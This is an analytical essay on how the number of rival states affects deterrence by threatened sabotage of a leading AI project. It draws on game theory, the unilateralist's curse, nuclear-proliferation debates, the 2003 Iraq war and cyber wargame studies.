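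In a mixed equilibrium, every state strikes with the same chance q and none can do better by changing its own behaviour. Striking and waiting must then be worth the same, because otherwise every state would choose the better one. Setting the two amounts equal gives

(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ = c/b.

Each state therefore waits with probability (c/b)^(1/(n − 1)). The probability that all n states wait is the nth power of this, (c/b)^(n/(n − 1)).

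That exponent is 2 with two rivals and 1.5 with three, and it approaches 1 as more join. Because c/b is less than 1, a smaller exponent gives a larger result, so the chance that nobody acts grows with n. The table uses an invented cost of one fifth of the benefit.

| Rivals facing the leader | Chance that each strikes | Chance that nobody strikes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
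| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% |

The first row is the standard case of the United States and China, with only one rival. Free-riding requires at least two rivals, because a single rival can't leave the sabotage to someone else. When c is small relative to b, free-riding weakens deterrence only slightly, since the chance that nobody acts never exceeds c/b, which is 20% here. The effect is larger when c is closer to b. If c were 80% of b, a lone rival would still strike for certain, but two rivals would both hold back 64% of the time.

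Rivals are less likely to free-ride on one another's attacks when attacks often fail, because a second attack is no longer redundant. Suppose each rival loses 100 units if the leader succeeds and 20 units if it attacks, and each attack works half the time. A state that knows another will attack still expects to lose 50 units from the leader's success. Attacking too would cut that expected loss to 25, which is worth the 20 units it loses by attacking. Better security at the leader's laboratories therefore gives rivals less reason to rely on one another, at least until security is so good that none of them attacks.

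The formula also assumes that all rivals are alike, and the mixed equilibrium gives strange results when they differ. In that equilibrium, each state's chance of striking has to keep the others indifferent between acting and waiting. If striking costs one of two rivals 20% of the benefit and the other 60%, the rival with the lower cost strikes 40% of the time and the one with the higher cost strikes 80% of the time. Real governments are unlikely to behave like this. The game also has equilibria in which one state always strikes and the rest never do. The state that risks least is the natural one to act, since its rivals would expect it to and it would know that they were leaving the job to it.

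That outcome preserves the threat but leaves the most willing saboteur to carry it out. An isolated state with few networks of its own has a low strike threshold, so it is also the most likely to attack a leader that has held back. More cautious governments would have been better at telling a racer from a restrained rival, but they don't act. Free-riding can therefore damage assurance even if the total chance of an attack stays the same.

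The order in which states act also matters. Konrad (2024), in *The collective security dilemma of preemptive strikes*, studies players who can each disable would-be raiders before a raid. The number of raids depends heavily on who decides first, and it is lowest when the least attractive targets decide before the more attractive ones. In the plain volunteer's dilemma, a fixed order leaves the whole burden to the last state in line, because the others can wait, knowing it will strike if nobody else has. In an AI race, the leader may be able to block the attack by the time that last state acts.

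Experiments, briefly reviewed in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025), support only part of the theory. As predicted, each person becomes less likely to volunteer as the group grows. But the experiments typically do not find that larger groups are less likely to produce at least one volunteer. This gives some reason to think the threat of sabotage could hold with many states, though laboratory participants are not risking a war, and some people volunteer because they feel they should.

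Governments face a similar problem in counter-terrorism. *Counterterrorism*, a game-theoretic analysis in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, finds that governments facing a common terrorist threat tend to do too little to attack the terrorists and too much to protect themselves. Attacking the terrorists helps every potential target, while much of the benefit of protection goes to the government that pays for it. This suggests that, in an AI race, many states would rather secure their own networks, or develop or steal better models, than sabotage the leader on everyone's behalf.

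Stopping an AI leader benefits some states more than others, however. If sabotage set back the United States, China might take the lead. A third state such as Russia would then face possible domination by China instead of the United States, so it might gain much less than b. China would gain more than b, because it would escape American dominance and also move into first place. The closest follower is therefore more likely to sabotage the leader than the simple model implies, and the other states are less likely to support the sabotage. But the follower also has to consider that success would make it the next target, a deterrent that does not exist with only two states.

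### The older argument about numbers

Political scientists argued over whether more powers make for more peace long before anyone applied the question to AI. Deutsch and Singer (1964), in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*, held that wars should become less frequent and less intense as a system moves from two powers towards several. Wayman (1984), in *Bipolarity and War*, sets out their two reasons. The first is that two powers oppose each other in every dispute and come to see each other as the enemy, whereas among several powers an opponent on one issue may be an ally on the next. The second is that each state has to divide its attention among the others, which makes it harder for any two to drive each other into an arms race.

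The number of pairs of states grows faster than the number of states. Among n states there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so two states form one pair, three form three, five form ten and ten form 45. A state that divided its attention equally among its rivals would give all of it to one rival if there were two states, and a quarter of it to each rival if there were five.

Kenneth Waltz, the best-known advocate of the opposite view, thought that divided attention leads states to miscalculate. His objection is more pressing when states threaten sabotage. Divided attention may slow an arms race, but a threat to stop a rival's breakthrough can work only if someone notices the breakthrough in time. Adding states also creates more pairs in which one government can misjudge another. Deutsch and Singer excluded radical changes in the effectiveness of weapons from their argument, and superintelligence would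 presumably be such a change.

Waltz (1981), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, gives two main reasons for preferring two great powers to several. First, two great powers rely on their own strength, which they can judge more accurately than a coalition's strength and loyalty. Second, each knows who threatens it and who has to respond. Among several powers, he writes, the result is "diffusion of dangers, confusion of responses". The volunteer's dilemma is a precise version of this problem.

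Yet in the same essay, Waltz argues that the slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries could make the world safer. The two positions are consistent because he did not expect a small nuclear arsenal to make its owner a great power, only to protect it by making war against it frighteningly destructive. He also thought middling states could not upset the balance between the superpowers by combining their arsenals, because the technology of nuclear forces matters more than their size and no government would trust another with the decision to use nuclear weapons.

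Neither point carries over easily to AI. A nuclear arsenal protects the state that owns it, but the ability to sabotage other countries' AI projects does not protect one's own. Separate sabotage attempts also add up, even without coordination, because one success may be enough. Lesser states that could not change the nuclear balance might therefore change the course of an AI race. Waltz's optimism also depends on nuclear forces being able to survive a surprise attack, while MAIM requires AI projects to be vulnerable to one.

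In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, a book-length debate with Waltz, the political scientist Scott Sagan accepts that nuclear deterrence could work if governments behaved rationally. He says it would require that no state launch a preventive war while its rival is still building a bomb, that both have forces that can survive a first strike, and that neither be prone to accidental or unauthorised use. He doubts that new nuclear states will meet these conditions, because decisions pass through military organisations with their own interests and routines.

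Sagan expects officers to be more inclined than civilians toward preventive war. Officers tend to think that if war is coming, it is better fought now, and they worry less about the political damage. They prefer offensive plans because these let them choose the time and place. They concentrate on the immediate operation and leave what follows to politicians. He thinks civilian control can restrain these tendencies but is missing in many new nuclear states.

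Officers who favour acting early make a threat of sabotage more believable, which discourages racing, but they also make their state more likely to attack a leader that has held back, which weakens the incentive to hold back. Sagan was writing about nuclear forces, and covert sabotage may be the work of intelligence agencies with different habits, so his findings are a reason to suspect this risk but don't measure it. Arms Control Wonk's *Kenneth Waltz* (2009) calls the debate an unfair fight, because Sagan needs to be right only once and Waltz every time. The suspicion matters more when there are many states, because small risks add up. Under the combined-strike formula, if ten governments each have a 1% chance of attacking without good cause, there is almost a 10% chance that at least one of them does.

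Sagan reports Waltz's argument about preventive war, that a country whose nuclear programme is bombed can start again, so the attacker must be ready to repeat the attack or occupy the country, and both are forbiddingly difficult. Sabotaging an AI project also tends to only delay it, but several states could share the work of repeating the sabotage, which would make a long campaign more practical than it is for one state alone.

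The danger might rise and then fall as weapons spread. Bueno de Mesquita and Riker (1982), in *An Assessment of the Merits of Selective Nuclear Proliferation*, assume that a conflict may turn nuclear if only one side has nuclear weapons, but is unlikely to if both do, because each fears retaliation. On that assumption, the chance of a two-state conflict turning nuclear rises as the first countries arm and falls to zero once all have, because the number of pairs with only one armed state rises and then falls. Ten states form 45 pairs, and only one side is armed in 16 of them when two states have weapons, 25 when five do, 16 when eight do, and none when all ten do.

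The second half of that curve, where the danger falls, depends on retaliation. A state without an AI project has little to fear from sabotage in return, however many other states can carry it out. If most newcomers have no AI project, their arrival raises the danger, and it does not fall later unless victims are prepared to retaliate by other means, such as sanctions or missiles. The theory applies better when attacker and victim both have valuable AI projects, and the spread of cyber capabilities might then make each more careful with the other.

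### Allies who wait and allies who follow

States also belong to alliances, so some will neither decide alone nor wait for the most willing state to act. In *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, Christensen and Snyder (1990) describe two opposite mistakes that states can make when there are several powers. Buck-passing means leaving a common threat for another state to deal with, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Chain-ganging means following a reckless ally into a war because losing that ally would be too dangerous. They argue that Waltz's theory cannot predict which mistake states will make, and that the outcome depends on whether governments think attack or defence has the advantage. A state that thinks attack is stronger may commit itself early because it fears its ally will fall before help arrives, while one that thinks defence is stronger can let others fight first.

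The start of the First World War is the usual example of a chain gang. As Wayman recounts, Germany felt surrounded and had only one European ally, Austria-Hungary, so it promised unconditional support in the dispute with Serbia. Austria-Hungary then made unreasonable demands, Russia mobilised, and Germany put its war plan into action. In 1956, by contrast, the United States could force Britain and France to back down after they seized the Suez Canal, because it did not depend on them for its security.

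Sabotage could draw states into a chain gang if a small state attacked an American laboratory, the United States retaliated, and a larger power felt obliged to defend the small state as its ally. It is hard to say whether governments would think attack has the advantage over defense. Lohn found arguments for both sides in cyber conflict, so governments might reasonably disagree, and one might pass the buck to others while another was already committing itself.

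Alliances can also reduce the number of independent decisions. If five cyber-capable states belong to two blocs, and each bloc's leader controls what its members do, the state ahead in the race faces something close to the two-state case. Richey (2020), in *Buck-passing, Chain-ganging and Alliances in the Multipolar Indo-Asia-Pacific*, expects rivalry between the United States and China to leave America's allies in the region less room to avoid taking sides. This would simplify the standoff in one respect, because a bloc's leader could restrain a reckless member. But covert sabotage weakens that restraint, because a member may be able to act without the leader's knowledge.

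### What the record of wars supports

Wayman tested both sides' claims against data on wars among the major powers from 1816 to 1965. He argued that they had used "bipolarity" for two different things. Power is bipolar when two states are so much stronger than the rest that each can defend itself without allies. Alliances are bipolar when nearly all states have joined one of two hostile camps. The early Cold War was bipolar in both senses. By the early 1970s, Europe still had two dominant powers, but the camps had loosened.

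The two features appear to have opposite effects. When two powers dominated, wars tended to be smaller, as Waltz would expect. When two camps divided the states between them, war was more likely, as Deutsch and Singer would expect, because there were fewer intermediaries and interests that cut across the divide. The twentieth-century data supported both patterns, but the nineteenth-century data supported only the first, and war seemed less likely when states were divided into two camps.

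If these results carried over to AI, a standoff would be safest with two dominant states and no rigid blocs. More independent saboteurs might help prevent blocs from forming, but they could also end the two leaders' dominance. A country can no longer ensure its own defence if its most important project depends on the restraint of five others, however far ahead it is in AI. On Wayman's reasoning, conflict might then be rarer but spread further once it began.

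This evidence only weakly supports such a conclusion. It consists of correlations from a period with few major powers, and Wayman himself calls the analysis ambiguous at points. The data also cover only wars, so covert sabotage would not appear in them unless it led to one. A system with fewer wars might therefore still have more attacks on AI projects.

### Third parties that the attacker has not counted

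Most of these arguments assume that everyone knows which states are involved. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026), a preprint about the "Dark Forest" argument that a civilisation should attack any other it discovers, does not. In its model, an agent that wants only to survive has found another within reach. The first agent can attack the other, collaborate with it or do neither. There may also be agents it has not noticed, and these may attack it, help it or attack the agent it has found.

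The question is how likely such outside interference can be before it upsets a decision based only on the known agent. Suppose striking is the better choice when no outsider acts, and call its advantage m, measured in extra periods of expected survival. Let a be the chance of surviving a quiet period and T the number of periods after the first. Striking is sure to remain the better choice, whatever the agent believes about the outsiders' behaviour, only while the chance that one of them acts is no more than

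m/(m + a(T − 1)).

In one of Dam's examples, the known agent is certain to keep attacking, which should make the case for striking as strong as possible. With a = 0.9 and T = 2, striking gives an expected 2.63 periods of survival, compared with 1.91 for doing neither. The limit is about 44.5%, and it falls to 39.8% over six later periods and 3.9% over two hundred. In the general model, the limit is always below one half, whichever course looks best.

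Striking can still be right past the limit, but some possible belief about the outsiders would favour another course. The result also assumes that the agent knows nothing that rules out any behaviour by outsiders it has not seen. Governments know which countries exist and a good deal about their alliances, though less about which of them could interfere covertly. The limit can also rise above one half if outsiders are slow to respond. In the same example over six periods, it reaches 76.8% when no outsider can respond before the fifth period.

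Outsiders sometimes make an attack safer for the attacker. In another of Dam's examples, striking reveals the attacker to a weak enemy, whose own attack causes a much stronger enemy to go elsewhere. The attacker then expects to last 4.87 periods out of seven instead of 1.97. Dam recommends no course of action, and a government could not plan on such luck. But a government applying the strike rule to a rival's AI project should include third states in its estimates. If they might punish the attacker, C is higher than it would be from the rival's retaliation alone. If they might continue the sabotage after a first attempt fails, the chance of eventually stopping the project is higher than s.

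## How separate estimates of a rival's progress lead to mistaken strikes

A government applying the strike rule has to estimate p, the chance that a rival's project will gain a decisive advantage if nobody interferes. If its estimate is too high, it may attack a project that posed no danger. This is one kind of miscalculated sabotage, which is sabotage based on a misjudgement of the target's progress, the effects of the act, or the reaction to it. It can happen even if nobody mistakes a malfunction for an attack. Several careful governments can cause it just by each acting on its own estimate.

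### What a government has to estimate

To estimate p, a government has to judge how capable the rival's AI already is, how fast it is improving, and whether a lead would be decisive. In a hypothetical example, p is the product of three chances: that the rival has begun to automate its AI research, that this will give it a lead nobody can close, and that the lead will let it overpower other states. A government that puts each chance at 70% gets a p of 34%, and one that puts each at 80% gets 51%. If both have a strike threshold of 40%, the first waits and the second strikes, although they differ by only ten points on each question.

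Capability is difficult to judge because the easiest things to observe are only loosely related to it. In his AI Frontiers article on observability, Jason Ross Arnold argues that computing power, chips and data centres are unreliable guides to a rival's progress. New algorithms and model designs and more efficient use of data may matter as much, and they can't be seen in satellite images. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model developed at much lower cost and with much less infrastructure than leading American ones. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Arnold also describes the opposite mistake, in which the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that it is surging ahead, when China is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

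Estimating speed requires several good measurements over time. Suppose a rival's AI must double in capability three more times to become dangerous. An observer who thinks each doubling takes eight months expects this to take two years, while one who thinks each takes four months expects it to take only one. Arnold expects progress to come in rapid spurts, which would make past measurements a poor guide. He also expects developers to spread the work over many laboratories and sites, and to release false information to look less advanced. A government that knows about such deception may discount reassuring evidence even when it is true.

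Whether a lead in AI would be decisive depends partly on how well a state's military can use it. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, points out that a state which develops a powerful AI system still has to build it into its military organisations, and may not do so effectively. She also doubts that a state can clearly threaten to punish the development of superintelligence if it can't say what superintelligence would look like or which indicators would show that a rival was close. If governments choose different indicators, one may conclude that a red line has been crossed because of work that another considers ordinary research.

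Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs could drive states to attack early or by mistake. They reply that any race to superintelligence carries this risk, and that MAIM would reduce it by adding transparency and verification. They think lax security and huge data centres make AI projects easy to sabotage. The same features would probably also make a big project hard to hide.

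From outside, a data centre running automated AI research may look much like one serving customers. To tell them apart, a government probably needs access to the developer's network or a source inside the company. The United States and China may have such access to each other's projects, but poorer states are less likely to have it. Some of the states with the lowest thresholds for striking may therefore also have the least reliable estimates of a rival's progress.

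Governments can spy to improve those estimates, but Arnold notes that the access needed to monitor a rival's project would also let them steal its secrets and catch up. A developer that discovers an intrusion can't easily tell whether the intruder was monitoring or stealing, and may respond with more secrecy, which makes the next estimate less accurate.

### When the most alarmed government decides

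If any one of several states can attack alone, the most alarmed of them determines whether an attack happens. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, describe the general problem, in which each member of a group can take some action alone and judges separately whether it would do more good than harm. Even if all the members want the same outcome and none is biased, the group will act too often, because it takes only one member who overestimates the benefits. In one of their hypothetical cases, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing particles into the atmosphere, and one does so although the other nineteen decide against it.

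Bostrom and his co-authors call this the unilateralist's curse. The combined-strike formula gives its size. If each of N members has a chance e of wrongly deciding to act, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − e)ᴺ. In one of their examples, a single member would wrongly act 16% of the time, and at least one member of a group of four would do so about half the time.

To see how this could happen with AI sabotage, suppose governments use intelligence to estimate how alarming a rival's project is. The project is harmless, so the correct estimate is zero. Each government's error follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1, which puts about two thirds of estimates between −1 and 1. A cautious government strikes only if its estimate is above 2, which happens by chance 2.3% of the time. If two such governments make independent errors, the chance that at least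 one strikes by mistake is 1 − 0.977², or about 4.5%.

If a third government joins them and strikes at any reading above 1, which happens by chance 15.9% of the time, the chance that at least one of the three attacks the harmless project rises to about 20%. The two cautious governments can do little about this, because the chance would still be 15.9% even if they never attacked.

The third government could also have a 15.9% chance of striking by mistake without being reckless. Suppose it also strikes only at a reading above 2, but its intelligence is worse, so its errors have a standard deviation of 2. It would require a higher reading if it knew its intelligence was poor, but not if it overrated its spies.

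A third observer also makes it more likely that somebody stops a dangerous project. If the project's true reading is 2, each of the two cautious governments has a 50% chance of striking it. The third government has an 84% chance, assuming its errors have a standard deviation of 1. Adding the third government raises the chance of at least one strike from 75% to 96%.

Whether this is worth the extra mistakes depends on how many projects are dangerous. Suppose ten out of a hundred are, and the governments judge each project once.

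| | Two cautious governments | With the third added |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous projects attacked, out of 10 | 7.5 | 9.6 |
| Harmless projects attacked, out of 90 | 4 | 18 |
| Share of attacked projects that were harmless | 35% | 65% |

The third government stops about two additional dangerous projects but causes nearly fourteen additional attacks on harmless ones. A government that believed superintelligence would end its independence might accept that tradeoff, but the developers of the harmless projects would not, and they would have less reason to hold back in future.

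### Why silence from other states proves little

A government can correct for the unilateralist's curse without talking to other governments. Bostrom and colleagues borrow the method from auctions, where the winner tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize's value. A sensible bidder asks what the prize is probably worth if everyone else has valued it less, and bids accordingly. Similarly, a government about to attack a rival's project should ask how dangerous the project is likely to be if no other government is alarmed enough to act.

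The more states that could act, the stronger the evidence each should need before acting. In one example from Bostrom and his colleagues, the action is as likely to be good as bad, and each agent's information is quite noisy. A lone agent should act if its estimate of the action's value is above zero. With two agents, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1.

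This is hard to apply to sabotage because the model assumes that everyone has the same goal. A state's rivals may be doing nothing because they expect to lose less from the project than it does, or because they fear retaliation more. They may also be free-riding, as in the volunteer's dilemma. Free-riding reduces mistaken strikes because each state is less willing to attack, but it also makes inaction less informative. An alarmed government could reasonably conclude that the others agree with it and are waiting for it to act.

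Bostrom and his colleagues also suggest sharing information or holding a vote. If an attack needed the agreement of two of the three governments in the invented example, the chance of a mistaken strike would fall from about 20% to under 1%. But rivals have obvious reasons not to tell one another what their spies have found or what they plan to sabotage. Bostrom and his colleagues also consider a country that joins a vote but intends to attack whatever the result. One such country would be enough to bring back most of the danger.

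### Shared intelligence and shared mistakes

So far, each government's errors have been independent of the others', but the governments may read the same research papers, buy the same satellite pictures and receive reports from the same allies. The next table uses the same three governments and harmless project. In the middle row, half of the variance in each government's error comes from a source they all share.

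| Errors | At least one strikes | All three strike |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 20% | 0.008% |
| Half shared | 18% | 0.3% |
| Identical | 16% | 2.3% |

Sharing intelligence makes an attack slightly less likely, because there are fewer separate chances for error. But the governments are also more likely to make the same mistake, so the chance that all three attack the harmless project rises from about one in 12,000 to one in 44. A developer attacked by three states at once might well assume that they had planned it together, and retaliate as if it were the start of a war.

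Governments can also mistake repeated reports from one source for independent confirmation. Suppose a government initially thinks there is a 10% chance that a project is dangerous. It then receives warnings from three allies, each three times as likely if the project is dangerous as if it is harmless. If the warnings are independent, the government's estimate should rise to 75%. If all three allies are repeating one informant, it should rise only to 25%. A government that attacks when its estimate exceeds 40% would therefore attack when it should have waited if it missed the common source.

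The shared error can also come from domestic politics. Rendall and colleagues cite the AI policy researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the claim that China is racing to superintelligence comes almost entirely from American actors. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the officials they advise and may benefit from a race. If several allied governments take advice from the same companies, they won't discover the exaggeration by comparing their estimates.

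### Attacking a programme that does not exist

A government can attack the wrong target even when its intelligence is neither biased nor careless. Debs and Monteiro (2014) show in *Known Unknowns* that a rational government may start a preventive war, fought to stop a rival from becoming stronger, without conclusive evidence that the rival is arming.

Most large and rapid shifts in power, they argue, result from military investments that states choose to make. These investments take time to have an effect, and another state can attack in the meantime. If everyone can see the investment, the threat of attack deters it and there is peace. If the investment may go undetected, a state is tempted to arm in secret and finish before its rivals can stop it. Its rivals know this, so they may attack even when they have found no evidence that it is arming.

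A much simpler game than theirs, with invented numbers, illustrates this. A target state secretly decides whether to build a weapon. It loses 15 by building, gains 100 if it succeeds, and loses 40 if it is attacked. An observing state finds proof of half of all real programmes and never finds false proof. The observer loses 100 if the target succeeds and 20 by attacking. Its attacks always work, so its strike threshold is 0.2.

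The target would always build if the observer never attacked without proof, but if the observer always attacked, the target would never build and the attacks would be pointless. In equilibrium, both therefore act unpredictably. The target builds a third of the time, and the observer attacks half the time when it finds nothing.

Neither side can then do better by changing its behaviour. A target that doesn't build is attacked half the time, for an expected loss of 20. A target that builds pays 15, is attacked 75% of the time and succeeds 25% of the time, for the same expected loss. The target builds on two out of every six occasions, and the observer finds proof on one of them. On the other five the observer finds nothing, but the target has a hidden programme on one. The chance of a hidden programme when the observer finds nothing is therefore 20%, which equals the observer's threshold, so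 the observer is indifferent between attacking and waiting.

Therefore, 80% of the attacks made without proof mistakenly hit a state that has no programme. In general this share is 1 − C/L, so it is larger when attacking has little downside for the attacker or when the feared loss is large.

Adding an observer with a lower threshold makes this worse. If a second observer could attack at a cost of 10, its threshold would be 0.1, which would deter the target from building in secret as often, reducing it to two occasions in eleven. The first observer would no longer attack without proof, but the second would, and 90% of its attacks without proof would be mistakes. The overall chance that a state with no programme is attacked on a given occasion would rise from 33% to 41%.

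Better detection can prevent mistaken strikes entirely. In this game, once an observer finds proof of more than about 61% of programmes, building in secret isn't worthwhile even if states attack only with proof, so no state needs to attack without it.

The same reasoning may apply to secret AI projects, but an AI company can't show that it has no programme in the way a country without uranium might, because it already has the chips and researchers that an attempt at superintelligence would need. It would have to show a suspicious government how it uses them, which is harder than showing that it lacks them.

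### How close is too close

A government may also be unsure how far a known programme has advanced. In a 2016 model of nuclear proliferation, the political scientists Muhammet Bas and Andrew Coe study a government that sees a rival's efforts and progress only imperfectly over time. It can tolerate the rival's programme while a weapon seems far off, and has most reason to attack when it thinks the programme is nearly complete. It may therefore start an unnecessary war if it overestimates the rival's progress, or wait too long if it underestimates it.

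Observers have many chances to misjudge a project that lasts for years. In the earlier invented example, each government judged a harmless project once, and the chance of a mistaken strike was 4.5% with two cautious governments and 20% with the third included. If they reviewed the project eight times and their errors were independent each time, the chances would be 31% and 83%. These figures are too high because real errors would carry over from one review to the next. Analysts who had already found a project harmless would probably also need stronger evidence to change their minds. But the risk still grows with repeated reviews, particularly if new officials or new sources keep reopening the question.

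With AI, a government can't safely wait until the last moment to attack, because by then the rival might be able to block it. A wider safety margin means acting earlier, on weaker evidence.

### Iraq in 2003

Debs and Monteiro illustrate their argument with the American-led invasion of Iraq in 2003. American leaders justified the invasion mainly by claiming that Iraq had kept chemical and biological weapons and was trying to build nuclear ones. Afterward, the Iraq Survey Group, an American-led team that searched for the weapons, found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

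The model fits several features of the case. The United States couldn't rule out a hidden programme, especially since Iraq had concealed nuclear work from international inspectors before 1991. It expected to win quickly, so C seemed low. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, its leaders feared what might happen if such weapons reached terrorists, so L seemed high. A government with those beliefs could attack even if it thought a programme fairly unlikely.

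Uncertainty about Iraq's nuclear programme was falling when the war began. United Nations inspectors had returned in November 2002, and by March 2003 they had found no evidence that the programme had been revived. A government that only wanted to know whether a programme existed could have learned more by waiting a few months. Some American officials distrusted the inspections because of Iraq's earlier deception. That partly explains why the United States didn't wait, but it doesn't explain why those officials were so confident that the weapons existed.

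Another objection is that the government didn't weigh the evidence as the model assumes. The political scientist David Lake had argued that rational bargaining explains the war poorly, because leaders on both sides deceived themselves and made biased decisions. Debs and Monteiro challenged several of his points. In a response on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, Lake called their article an important addition to the theory. The two explanations are compatible, since a government can have good reason to act under uncertainty and still exaggerate the danger.

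The strongest objection is that American leaders may have wanted to remove Saddam Hussein whatever weapons he had. If so, the invasion wasn't a mistaken strike, and better intelligence would not have prevented it. Historians still disagree about how much the weapons mattered. The case shows that a powerful state can attack a programme that does not exist, but it is weaker evidence that uncertainty caused the attack.

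American claims about mobile biological weapons laboratories relied heavily on one Iraqi informant, code-named Curveball, whose false account reached Washington through German intelligence. Errors shared in this way can mislead several governments at once. American investigators also concluded that Saddam had kept some ambiguity about his weapons to deter Iran. An AI developer that exaggerated its progress to impress one rival could similarly alarm another. With only one rival, it would not have to consider how a second might react.

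Sabotage is also much cheaper than an invasion. The United States had to send an army to Iraq, whereas a state that hacks a data centre may hope to go unidentified. In the simple game, a lower C means a larger share of attacks made without proof are mistakes. Each mistake would probably do less harm than the Iraq war, unless the victim retaliated.

### Mistakes about who would win

A government deciding whether to strike also has to estimate C, which depends on how the victim would respond and who would win a war between the two. Rendall and colleagues attribute much of the danger of miscalculation in an AI race to this estimate. Governments can count planes and missiles but not AI, and tests of what AI systems can do are imprecise and often wrong. Rival governments are therefore likely to reach different conclusions about how AI has changed the balance of power, and both may enter a war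 expecting to win.

Hidden cyberattacks make mistaken strikes more likely. A government may enter a confrontation without knowing that an enemy has compromised its systems. If it knew, it might back down, but the enemy can't reveal its access without losing it. With several cyber-capable states, a government might also have to wonder whether a country outside the dispute has broken into its networks.

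Rendall and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest in a crisis, when leaders have little time and large amounts of AI-generated data to interpret. AI could also make deception and propaganda easier, including by third parties. Lonergan cites the researcher Edward Geist, who argues that AI may help states deceive one another more than it helps them see clearly, and that this could preserve nuclear deterrence by making a disarming first strike harder. Deception would have a different effect on MAIM, because states need to see a rival's project to know when to sabotage it.

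Rendall and colleagues also give reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Superintelligence is still theoretical, so leaders may dismiss it as science fiction. They may be unable to eliminate a rival's programme, and the two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons. But the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and a government might do so again if it were clear that a rival's AI had begun to improve itself rapidly.

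If leaders are currently too dismissive, they are more likely to miss a dangerous project than to attack a harmless one. A surprising breakthrough could quickly change that. Every government would learn of it at about the same time, so several might become too alarmed at once.

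## Why states test one another's threats

Satellite photographs of a rival's data centres don't show whether the rival is willing to fight. The leading state in an AI race has to guess whether a rival's threat of sabotage is a bluff, and its rivals have to guess whether the leader would retaliate. If a government can't find out by asking, it may provoke another government slightly and watch how the other responds.

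### Why asking doesn't work

War is wasteful, so two governments that agree on who would win should both prefer a settlement. If one country has an 80% chance of beating another, they could divide whatever they disagree about roughly in that proportion and avoid the losses of fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on superintelligence, starts from the puzzle of why wars still happen, which it takes from James Fearon's *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995).

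Fearon gives two main reasons why rational governments fight. First, each knows more than its rivals about its own strength and resolve (how much loss it would accept to get its way), and can gain by misrepresenting them. Second, a government may be unable to commit to keeping a bargain.

Threats of sabotage are hard to judge because other states cannot see whether the state making the threat would carry it out. A state willing to sabotage the leader's project has every reason to announce it, but so does a state that would never dare, because if the leader believes the threat, the race stops without any sabotage. So the leader learns little from the announcement. Delaney points out that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little, and that the United States might therefore dismiss a threat that China meant.

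Governments can also gain by hiding their resolve. One that has decided to strike covertly may play down its alarm so that the leading state doesn't search its own networks for intruders. The leader therefore can't trust a calm statement any more than an angry one. If it has several rivals, it has to interpret statements from each of them, and each may be speaking partly to its allies or its own public.

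A government can test a rival to learn about its private resolve, but testing cannot solve the commitment problem, which the essay on superintelligence describes as the greater danger. Even if two governments knew exactly what each would risk, they could still doubt each other's promises of restraint.

### Why proving a cyber threat can ruin it

A country that wants others to fear its missiles can show them on television. The United States publicises successful missile-defence tests for this reason, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine. Observers who have seen a weapon work know it exists, though they still have to judge whether its owner would use it. A state can't display its cyber operations in the same way, because it has to plan and carry them out in secret.

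In *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) study how the secrecy of cyber capabilities affects a crisis between nuclear powers. If a state reveals how it can break into a network, the target can repair the flaw or rearrange its systems. Gartzke and Lindsay conclude that cyber operations, unlike nuclear weapons, are better used than threatened.

A state that demonstrates its ability to sabotage a rival can lose much of that ability. Take the earlier invented state with C = 20, L = 100 and s = 0.5, whose strike threshold is 0.4. Suppose it proves its access to the leader's training cluster by leaving a harmless file there, and the leader's engineers then find and close the route. If s falls to 0.1, the threshold rises to 2. Because no probability can exceed 1, the strike rule would then never favor an attack.

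This conflicts with a central recommendation of MAIM's supporters. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI* urges the United States to make clear that any rival's destabilising AI project will provoke retaliation, and to expand its ability to mount cyberattacks. The United States can announce the policy and the larger budget, but it can't show a rival the particular weakness it would exploit.

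The problem is worse when several saboteurs depend on the same weakness. Two states might both have entered a laboratory's network through one flaw in its remote-access software. If the first reveals its access as a warning, the laboratory fixes the flaw and both states lose access. The second state therefore has a reason to use its access before the first gives its warning.

*A sliding scale of secrecy* describes governments discussing their cyberattacks more openly than they used to. A state's record can also make its threats credible, since a country that has damaged one foreign network can probably damage another. But an old operation against a power company is weak evidence of current access to a well-defended AI laboratory.

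### What players did with a hidden weapon

It is hard to find out how leaders treat such weapons, because when a threat works, there is no attack to observe. Booth and Reddie (2026) argue in *Can Cyber Operations Be Deterred?* that wargames can help, since researchers can watch a player prepare an attack, receive a threat and change course.

The political scientists Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran one of the largest such games and published the results in 2023. Their 580 players worked in groups, each acting as the leadership of an invented nuclear-armed state in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. The researchers varied whether a group had a cyber exploit, a way of attacking the computer systems that controlled the rival's nuclear weapons, and whether it knew that its own systems were vulnerable to such an attack. Some groups had both conditions, some had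 one and some had neither.

The researchers found no immediate pressure on players to use nuclear weapons first out of fear of a cyberattack. The greater danger came from groups that had an exploit and trusted it too much, because they planned more aggressive campaigns against the rival's nuclear forces. Groups that knew of a weakness in their own systems were more inclined to give subordinates the authority to launch or to automate the decision, which raises the risk of an accident.

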